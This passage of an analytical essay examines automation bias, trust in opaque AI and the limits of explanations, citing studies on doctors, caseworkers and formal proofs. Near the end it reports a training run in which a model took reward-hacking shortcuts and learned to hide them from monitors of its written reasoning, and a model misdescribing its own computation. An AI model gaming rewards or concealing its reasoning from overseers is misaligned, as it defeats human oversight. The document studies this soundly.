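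The puzzles also differ from most work because a participant could check an answer in seconds with some arithmetic. A caseworker can't check a fraud score that way, so she might defer to it even more. But she might defer less because she knows her job and a wrongful suspension matters more than a wrong answer to a puzzle. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that they tested one type of reasoning in a single session. Shaw told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild".

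### Doctors with faulty advice

A trial in Pakistan tested whether professional training protects people from relying too much on machines. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

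Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

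*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, tested a remedy. The team gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The lights directed their attention to the recommendations that most needed checking, which helps when checking everything takes too long. But the ratings were averages from three other language models. A doctor who relies on them is trusting several machines instead of one, and would still see a green light if all of them made the same error.

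Experience helps to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Good software would also produce a run of correct answers like the first ten in its first weeks in an office.

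Some groups of professionals defer less than others. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, found that participants, most of them nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. Like Skitka's students, they reported less trust in the wrong advice but often took it anyway. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues studied in 2025. The dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. They were specialists classifying images in their own field, so they may have been better able to judge the AI's advice.

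### Whether accountability makes people check

If people stop checking because each check achieves so little, having to answer for mistakes should give them a stronger reason to continue. DeBardeleben's argument that people decide differently when they expect to answer for a decision implies the same. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea. Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. What people are accountable for matters because they attend to whatever they will have to defend. A caseworker whose manager asks only how many claims she has processed has a reason to check less.

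The result has only partly held up. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an automated aid. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more mistakes than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but accountability eliminated this difference. This supports the earlier finding, although the participants were again students.

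The effect did not appear in professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, a study from the late 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots in either group who *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. An earlier paper, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), had reported the same link in both students and pilots. The link does not prove that feeling accountable makes people check, since conscientious people may do both. The experimenters' instructions may have added little because the pilots already expected to answer for their flying.

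Reminders seem to achieve even less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which telling users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. A reminder falls well short of accountability as Bovens defines it, because nobody asks the user any questions. An on-screen notice telling the caseworker that she, not the software, makes the decision may therefore change who gets blamed without changing how carefully she reads the file.

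When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they also tended to remember evidence that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A caseworker could likewise sincerely tell a tribunal that she had noticed something odd in the bank statements before she stopped the payments, when she had seen only the score. The tribunal would need a record of which files she had opened.

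### When following the machine is the better choice

People can also trust machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and relying on a person's, often their own. Participants who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. Both findings could hold if people begin with high expectations of a machine and then judge its errors more harshly than human ones. Shaw and Nave did not find this reaction in their third experiment, where people who received feedback followed good advice more often than those who received none.

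People also make mistakes by ignoring a system that outperforms them, though this attracts less attention than following a bad one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial published in 2024, gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors who could use it gained little of its advantage.

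An essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, reported by *Medical Economics*, argues that when AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people and AI working together, so a doctor who supervises it may make care worse. Suppose, for example, that a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a doctor overrules it in 20. If she corrects four errors but changes 16 right answers to wrong ones, accuracy falls to 78%. If she overrules it in only five cases, correcting the same four errors and changing one right answer to a wrong one, accuracy rises to 93%.

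Deferring to a more accurate system is rational when a person cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Some automation bias may be acceptable in return for the system's help. In a 2023 study that BrainFacts describes, AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%, which is about nine fewer errors per hundred scans. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than two per hundred scans.

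Caseworkers have no such reason to defer to the benefits office's original software, which was wrong about nearly three flags in four. They also have information the software lacks, such as a letter from the bank explaining why an account moved. With a far better system, they might have little to add. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interaction* (2022) found that users of such a system may rightly feel that they contribute little, and may interfere more than they should. It also found that observers, such as managers, may overestimate the user's contribution and hold her responsible for a bad outcome when she was right to trust the system. A caseworker who expects such blame has a reason to overrule good advice, or at least to look as though she has checked it.

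## Whether proven reliability can replace understanding

A doctor who defers to a more accurate system relies on its track record instead of knowing why it is right. People have long trusted human experts in much the same way, and both defenders and critics of opaque AI start from this comparison.

### Knowing things on other people's authority

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) begins with things he believes without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could investigate any one of these beliefs, but he doesn't have time to investigate them all. He argues that a layperson who has good reason to think an expert has done the necessary research also has good reason to believe her, even if he couldn't follow her evidence. A layperson who insisted on judging everything for himself would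 have cruder and less reliable beliefs, so Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself.

Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a physics paper with 99 authors. One of them told him that about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 of the events they wanted. Many authors would not have known how the team reached a given number in the paper. Hardwig thinks that either each author knew the result "vicariously", without having all the evidence, or only the team as a whole knew it.

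He limits this deference. The chain of authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence, and a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. The jurors who convicted Seema Misra had a similar reason for caution, since the engineer who testified about Horizon worked for the company that supplied it.

Opaque AI extends the chain, so that a scientist relies on a colleague who relies on a program nobody can follow. The program's developers have evidence that it is usually right, but their only evidence for a particular result may be that the program produced it. Hardwig was writing about people, and his argument does not settle whether the chain can end with such a program.

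### Whether somebody must be able to answer for the instrument

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that proven reliability cannot replace understanding. Scientists cannot recheck most of what their colleagues do, so they have to trust them not to invent data, steal ideas or take unreasonable risks. Such trust makes sense only towards people who can take responsibility for their actions. Peer review and careful records help keep it rational, though reviewers have to be honest too.

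Instruments used to fit into this arrangement. A biologist who couldn't explain her microscope could trust the engineers who built it, because they understood it and could answer for it. Koskinen thinks essentially opaque AI has broken this arrangement. Suppose an image classifier sorts a million photographs of cells into healthy and diseased. In doubtful cases it must lean towards missing disease or towards raising false alarms, which is partly a judgement about which mistake is worse. If nobody can follow how it sorts those cases, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for that judgement, and Koskinen calls relying on the classifier blind.

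She means that nobody can see how the program reaches its results. Trust can also be blind in a different way, when no check would reveal a failure. A laboratory that compares a sample of the classifier's results with a pathologist's every month would notice if the classifier got worse, even if nobody there could explain any of its results.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that Koskinen's standard would also rule out trusting people. He imagines a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She cites the plaques she saw, her training on thousands of scans, and her record of accurate diagnoses. She can't guarantee that nothing else influenced her, because much of her thinking is hidden from her. Peters argues that if her colleagues may trust her anyway, scientists may also trust developers who have tested an opaque model thoroughly and can show, with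 reasonable confidence, which features influenced its results.

Koskinen anticipated part of this reply. She argues that science can tolerate opaque minds because scientists have to support their conclusions, however they reached them, with reasons that others can examine. The radiologist's colleagues can look at the same plaques. But they could also look at the scan if a machine had made the diagnosis, so the two cases are similar for a single diagnosis. Koskinen's objection is stronger against the classifier that sorts a million cells, because nobody will look at most of those cells again.

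The two philosophers disagree less about who is responsible for a bad result. Peters fears that developers could use opacity to escape responsibility, even though they choose the training data, run the tests and decide how to constrain the model. In a response that Peters quotes, Koskinen agrees that developers are morally responsible for releasing tools whose workings they cannot vouch for. Peters also thinks that trust comes in degrees, so scientists could trust AI-based research somewhat less than research done by people alone and still trust it enough.

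Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, rejects a premise that both of them accept, that science depends on trust. A baseball manager does not trust even his best hitter to get a hit. Ty Cobb, who has the best career average, got about 366 hits per 1,000 at-bats. The manager relies on his hitters because they can hit and they try to. Machery thinks scientists can rely on colleagues in the same way, given good evidence of their competence and intentions, without assuming that any particular report is sound. His account does not apply unchanged to software, which has no intentions, but people can collect evidence of a program's competence.

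### Computational reliabilism

Computational reliabilism is a theory about when such evidence justifies belief. It builds on Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, under which a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot explain the reliable process behind it. Goldman also pointed out that laypeople can sometimes check an expert's record without sharing the expertise. For example, someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still check an astronomer's prediction by watching the sky that day.

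Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations. They defined a person's belief at a given time as justified if it results from a reliable simulation (quoted in Hatherley 2025, *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*). They named four grounds for calling a simulation reliable: tests of the program and its results, checks that the results hold when the assumptions vary, a history of success with similar methods, and expert knowledge.

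Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán calls an algorithm reliable if it tends to produce true results most of the time. Past results alone do not establish this tendency. A thermometer that would fail in freezing weather is unreliable even if it has only been used in warm weather. Nobody can observe the tendency directly, so Durán looks for three kinds of indicators: technical performance, scientific practice and social scrutiny.

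He illustrates them with BenevolentAI, a system that searches links between drugs, genes and diseases. In 2020 it identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Its search method had a good record on problems of this type, which is an indicator of technical performance. It also used accepted knowledge of how drugs act on cells, which connected it to scientific practice. Social scrutiny came from other researchers, who warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the team accepted limits on its use. The RECOVERY trial in British hospitals later found that 12% of patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who did not.

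Durán's main warning concerns a face classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people without convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The program scored 0.954 on a common measure of performance. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but the measure is the chance that the program ranks a random "criminal" photograph above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the program, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. The original program had therefore found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

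Durán argues that the classifier still gave nobody a justified belief that a particular person was a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on the law, and no accepted theory connects crime with the distance between someone's eyes. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, suggested that the classifier had learned to detect smiles, because many of the "non-criminal" photographs came from web pages for which people tend to choose flattering pictures of themselves. A reliabilist can therefore say that the classifier was reliable at telling two collections of photographs apart, and that nobody had shown it could do anything else.

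Even a correct prediction can mislead. Durán cites work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on models that predict which pneumonia patients are most at risk. The models rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which matched the hospital records because hospitals had treated those patients so intensively that they usually recovered. A doctor who sent them home because of the prediction would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

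Durán's theory requires much more than a high score, which makes it more plausible but also less of an alternative to understanding. It doesn't require anyone to follow how the program reaches its result, but someone still has to know enough about crime to doubt that faces reveal it, or enough about hospitals to ask why asthma seemed to protect people. Durán also admits that he has no general method for weighing his indicators or resolving conflicts between them. If a vendor pointed to its accuracy figures and a criminologist said that the factors behind them made no sense, the benefits office could not use the theory to decide whom to believe.

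### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors often accept a good record in place of an explanation when they prescribe drugs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium for more than half a century, and researchers still do not fully know why it works. London argues that when medical knowledge is this incomplete, doctors who insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy may do patients more harm than good.

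A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The reasoning was sensible, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The doctors understood part of how the drugs worked, but they learned only from the trial that the drugs were killing people.

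London's comparison supports trials more than accuracy figures. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, while many tests of AI systems only measure how often the output matches a label. To run something like a drug trial, the benefits office would show caseworkers the scores of some claimants, chosen at random, and hide the rest. It would then count the frauds stopped and the rent payments missed in each group.

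Patients and claimants also need different things. A patient with a headache wants it to stop, and will seldom feel wronged if nobody can explain how the tablet works. He can also refuse to take it. The claimant did not choose to have a score, and the office has stopped her income because it suspects her of something. A successful trial would justify using the software but, like the accuracy figure, would not explain why the office suspects her.

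### Roger and the hippopotamus

Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity many of these writers use, came to doubt that ordinary reliabilism suits neural networks. He imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but one day he calls a cube a hippopotamus. The mistake hardly changes his accuracy, but it would make anyone wonder whether he ever knew what a cube was.

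Image classifiers make mistakes like Roger's. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Koskinen describes a small, round, brightly coloured patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool classifiers. When the patch appears in a photograph, classifiers tend to label the photograph a toaster, whatever else it shows. Some ordinary, unaltered photographs cause similar errors.

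Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs, who posed the dilemma about "trustworthy AI", use Roger to argue that we learn less from a machine's error rate than from a person's. When people hear that a radiologist is wrong in 1% of cases, they assume that she makes the usual human mistakes, such as confusing two similar diseases. A machine with the same error rate might make what Rathkopf and Heinrichs call a "strange error", such as mistaking a brain tumour for meningitis because of a pattern in the scan that no doctor would notice or think relevant. Developers cannot foresee what form such errors will take, so the two also want compensation that does not depend on finding someone to blame.

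A reliabilist can reply that strangeness does not make a mistake more harmful. A patient whose tumour goes untreated is no better off if the doctor's mistake was understandable. If a machine makes 10 serious mistakes where doctors make 50, patients have good reason to prefer the machine, however odd its mistakes are. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that it would often be hard to justify replacing an accurate but strange system with a less accurate one. Some strange errors, such as reporting that a cell is a hippopotamus, are also easy to catch before a laboratory acts on them.

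Strange errors make reliability harder to establish. They suggest that the developers' tests left out some of the cases that matter, and more testing can reduce that doubt but not remove it. If 1,000 randomly chosen test cases produce no strange errors, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. A system that handles a million claims could still make up to about 3,000 such errors. Humphreys suggested accepting only systems whose worst errors stay within a fixed distance of the truth, but nobody can test every possible input to confirm this.

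Fraud scores also hide strange errors, because any score between 0 and 100 looks plausible. If the software gave a claimant 87 because someone had scanned her form at a slight angle, the caseworker would see the same score as if she had forged a payslip.

### When the doctor and the system disagree

Reliabilism seems to imply that when an expert and a system disagree, we should follow whichever is right more often. Suppose that a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 900 of 1,000 patients and a system does so for 960. If they never make a mistake about the same patient, they will disagree about 140 patients, and the system will be right about 100 of them. If some of their mistakes coincide, the system will be right in an even larger share of their disagreements. A doctor who knows only these figures should defer to the system.

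Hatherley objects that doctors often cannot tell who is more reliable, because the answer may be different for the whole population, the local community and patients with a particular disease. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 patients have had an operation that changes how their scans look.

| | Patients | Doctor right | System right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier operation | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| No earlier operation | 950 | 855 | 940 |
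| All patients | 1,000 | 900 | 960 |

The doctor should trust her own judgement about the 50 and defer to the system about everyone else. She would then be right about 985 patients, more than either could manage alone. To do this, she needs to know where the system fails, though not how it works. Somebody must therefore have recorded its results separately for patients who had the operation, which people are unlikely to do unless they already suspect that the operation matters. So medical knowledge helps the doctor use the system even if its workings remain opaque.

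Where a system is used can matter as much as a patient's medical history. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Its developers reported success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. This shows that a good record in one country may not settle a disagreement in another. It does not prove that the system was wrong, since the local doctors could have been mistaken.

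Hatherley wrote in 2025 that AI systems had rarely, if ever, proved clearly more reliable than experts. That claim is harder to defend now, because a language model working alone had already outscored doctors in the 2024 trial, and models have improved a great deal since. His point about groups still stands, because a system that is much better overall can be worse for some patients.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply reliabilism to the doctor and the system as a team. If the two have done better together than either did alone, that is some evidence that their joint decisions are reliable. But it is only one indicator, because two poor performers can do better together and still perform badly. The doctor also can't tell from the team's past performance whether to overrule the system about a particular patient.

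Even strong supporters of reliabilism do not recommend automatic deference. In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma argued that medical AI needs to be reliable more than it needs to be transparent. Lang (2021) reports in *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, a commentary on their paper, that they still want doctors' expertise and patients' wishes to temper the system's authority. A system might be right that a treatment would prolong a patient's life, but the patient might still refuse it because she would rather be at home.

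### Systems that change after testing

An aspirin tablet works the same way from one year to the next, but an AI system may not. Hatherley describes how a system can get worse because the world around it changes. If a celebrity announces that she has a rare disease, for example, many more people may ask for tests, and the mix of patients will then differ from the one the system was trained on. Developers respond by retraining the system on newer data, which usually helps but can also introduce errors.

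A doctor might therefore enter the same symptoms for two patients, one before an update and one after, and get two different diagnoses. She might also get different diagnoses at two hospitals that had each updated their own copy. Hatherley calls it *update opacity* when experts cannot explain why the new version gives a different answer from the old one. The newer answer is not always better, so the doctor cannot assume that the update corrected a mistake.

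A new version of a system can be more accurate on average and still make many new errors. Suppose the old version was right about 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right about 930. The new version might have corrected 80 of the old mistakes but introduced 50 new ones. Gagan Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 850 out of 900, or about 94%. A caseworker who had learned from experience which of the system's scores to trust would now be wrong to trust some of them.

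A reliabilist can answer that the definition already addresses this problem because it ties a belief to the system that produced it at a particular time. Evidence about one version justifies trust in that version, and developers should test the next one before anyone relies on it. The High Court, for example, assessed the versions of Horizon separately.

Hatherley thinks testing the software alone is not enough, because people develop a sense of when to rely on it. Bansal and colleagues found that updates disrupted this sense, and that people and software together made more mistakes until users had adjusted. If a system changes every other day, its users may never catch up. Developers could avoid updates with low compatibility scores, but would sometimes have to give up a more accurate version. They could also publish a note on how performance had changed, but a doctor could seldom use it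 to judge whether the new answer about her patient was right.

Human experts change their minds too, and colleagues do not always know why. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, frequent changes to official guidance on protective equipment confused many doctors. Hatherley accepts that update opacity is a problem wherever it occurs, but thinks it is worse in software. A doctor can usually ask a colleague why her advice changed, and one colleague's change of mind affects far fewer patients than an update to a widely used system.

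### Proofs that nobody has grasped

Mathematicians can avoid many of these problems because a computer can check a proof directly, so they don't have to rely on the record of whoever produced it. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After several years, a panel of 12 referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all of it. Hales and his colleagues then spent more than a decade translating it into a form that a computer could check from beginning to end.

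A proof checker such as Lean requires the theorem and every step of its proof to be written in a formal language. Its *kernel*, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic and what the proof has already established. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone might write the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). The kernel accepts this step because it follows from the basic rules of arithmetic. If the person had written 2(*a* − *b*) by mistake, the kernel would reject the step.

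Lean's kernel checks a proof of a million steps the same way it checks a short one, so nobody has to hold the whole argument in mind. It also doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an unreliable AI model found the proof, because if the model got worse, the kernel would reject more of its attempts. People still have to trust the kernel, and programmers have occasionally found bugs in such programs. But a kernel is short enough for experts to read closely, and others have written separate programs that recheck Lean proofs.

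Koskinen would have little reason to object to an AI model that finds proofs in this way. She agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when scientists use AI only to generate an idea and then justify it separately. A formal proof is a public justification that anyone with a computer can check, and it would be just as good if the model had produced it by accident.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts had computer-checkable proofs (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). For the rest, readers had to check the argument themselves or trust the model's record.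 The three withdrawals are only 0.4% of the manuscripts, but that figure excludes any errors not found within a day.

A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, but it could not detect a wrong sign in the theorem itself, so people still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a proof by its model Claude that settles the problem, and that a formal version passed computer checkers. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space, other than the zero point alone, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not.

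If someone had left "infinite-dimensional" out of the formal statement, a one-line proof would have been enough. The only smaller subspace of a one-dimensional space is its zero point, so any operator on the space would be a counterexample. Lean would accept that proof because it is correct, even though it would not address the problem mathematicians had been trying to solve for decades.

Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction on whole numbers that start at zero gives 2 − 3 = 0, so a formula with subtraction may not mean what a reader expects. Lean also lets authors leave gaps in a proof or add their own assumptions. To catch these, someone has to read the list of assumptions that Lean can produce for a finished proof.

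These checks are usually much shorter than the proof, though they can require great expertise. OpenAI's computer-checked proof of 26 October established that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, which proof checkers do not test for.

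A checked proof also leaves mathematicians wanting to know *why* the theorem is true. They can delete one of the theorem's assumptions and run the checker again, which is a version of the "what if" test of understanding. If the proof fails, they know that this proof needs the assumption, but not whether another proof could do without it. They can also study the proof for new ideas. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of computation, on the same day as the 722 manuscripts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

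Programmers can use the same methods to prove that software meets a precise requirement, such as that an accounting system never records the same delivery of cash twice. Such a proof would have ruled out the fault in Dalmellington, if somebody had thought to write down the requirement. It is much harder to see how anyone could prove that a fraud score is right, because whether a claimant has been dishonest depends on facts about her life that may not be in the office's records.

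## What explanations of a system's decisions can and cannot do

Nobody can prove that a fraud score is right, but the benefits office could try to explain it. Vendors offer tools that list the factors behind a score, and a chatbot will explain any answer on request. The usefulness of an explanation depends on who receives it and what that person has to decide.

The caseworker has to decide whether to act on the score. It would help her to know that blank address records are raising scores this month, because she could then hold back the affected flags. The claimant has to decide whether to dispute the suspension, so she needs to know about the two bank changes that raised her score. Voters and members of parliament have to judge whether the office should score claimants at all. One claimant's bank history won't help them much, because they need to know how many honest people lose their payments,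 who those people are, and why managers chose a threshold of 80.

### How software explains a score

A list of forty weighted rules needs no separate explanation, because anyone can add up the weights. For more complex models, developers often use a second program that analyzes the model from outside. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes two popular methods, LIME and SHAP.

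LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one person's record, runs them through the system, and fits a short list of weights to the results. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line may fit well there and be badly wrong elsewhere on the curve, so the next claimant needs a different line. They regard the resulting explanation as a rationalization of the decision.

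SHAP divides a score among the factors that produced it. Suppose the claimant has also moved house. She would have scored 40 with neither the move nor the bank changes, 84 with only the bank changes, 70 with only the move, and 87 with both. The bank changes add 44 points if the program counts them first and 17 if it counts them after the move, an average of 30.5. The move adds 30 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 16.5. The two averages add up to 47, the difference between 40 and 87.

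Without the move, the claimant would have scored 84 and still lost her payments. But if she reads that the move added 16.5 points, she will probably think she would have scored 70.5 and kept them. The arithmetic is correct, but she can't use it to work out what would have happened without the move, and answering that kind of question is a test of whether someone understands a result. To find the answer, the office has to run her record again without the move.

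Checking an explanation is hard because nobody has an independent account of what the system did. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) therefore want each explanation method to give similar explanations in similar cases, and different methods to agree. They don't consider agreement alone enough, since several methods could make the same mistake.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They argue that if the second model matched the first completely, the first would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining. They conclude that any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and they would rather have experts verify a system's outputs. But an explanation can leave out most of a model and still make a correct claim about it. If the office reruns the claimant's record without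 the bank changes and the score falls to 70, then the system would have given her 70 without them, even if nobody knows anything else about how it works.

### When a system explains itself

A language model can explain its own answers, but it generates the explanation in much the same way as any other text, and the explanation may not match the computation that produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how an Anthropic model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another calculated the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the one, which it had not used.

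Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach its answer, but it may still leave things out. Training can make the omissions worse. Developers reward a model for good results, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

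Results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) show that the model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

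In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The effect appeared in a single small run, separate from any model Google released. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading a model's reasoning can still be worthwhile. But a vendor could produce a similar effect by training its software to write explanations that caseworkers rate highly, because caseworkers can tell whether an explanation sounds sensible but usually not whether it is true.

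### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a true explanation helps the caseworker only if it makes her better at telling good flags from bad ones. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and explaining it to only some of them.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations improved decisions overall, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People may simply have become more willing to follow the system, which improves decisions as long as the system is usually right. Telling staff to overrule the system less often might have the same benefit.

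In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also made people rely more on an AI system's predictions. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People who saw only the prediction seemed best at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Those given the most persuasive explanations took the longest to answer, so haste does not explain the result.

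Explanations can also raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small experiment in which participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. When they also saw its explanation, they became more confident, but their accuracy was 48.8%. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying every answer.

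Some explanations help people judge a system's answers. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with AI systems and could change their minds after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes by 12%. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. On difficult mazes, people followed fewer wrong answers when the AI marked its route, because checking a marked route takes less effort than finding one. In the same way, a caseworker would gain more from a note that points her to two lines in a bank statement than from a paragraph about the claimant's risk profile.

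An explanation helps a user check a system's decision only if she wants to check it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people more inclined to rely on an AI system used its explanations more often, while those less inclined turned to the underlying evidence. "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed," one participant wrote. The correlation between reliance and the use of explanations was small, at 0.26, and does not show which caused the other. Still, it suggests that the people who read explanations most may be the least likely to check the evidence behind them.

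### Trusting a system and questioning it

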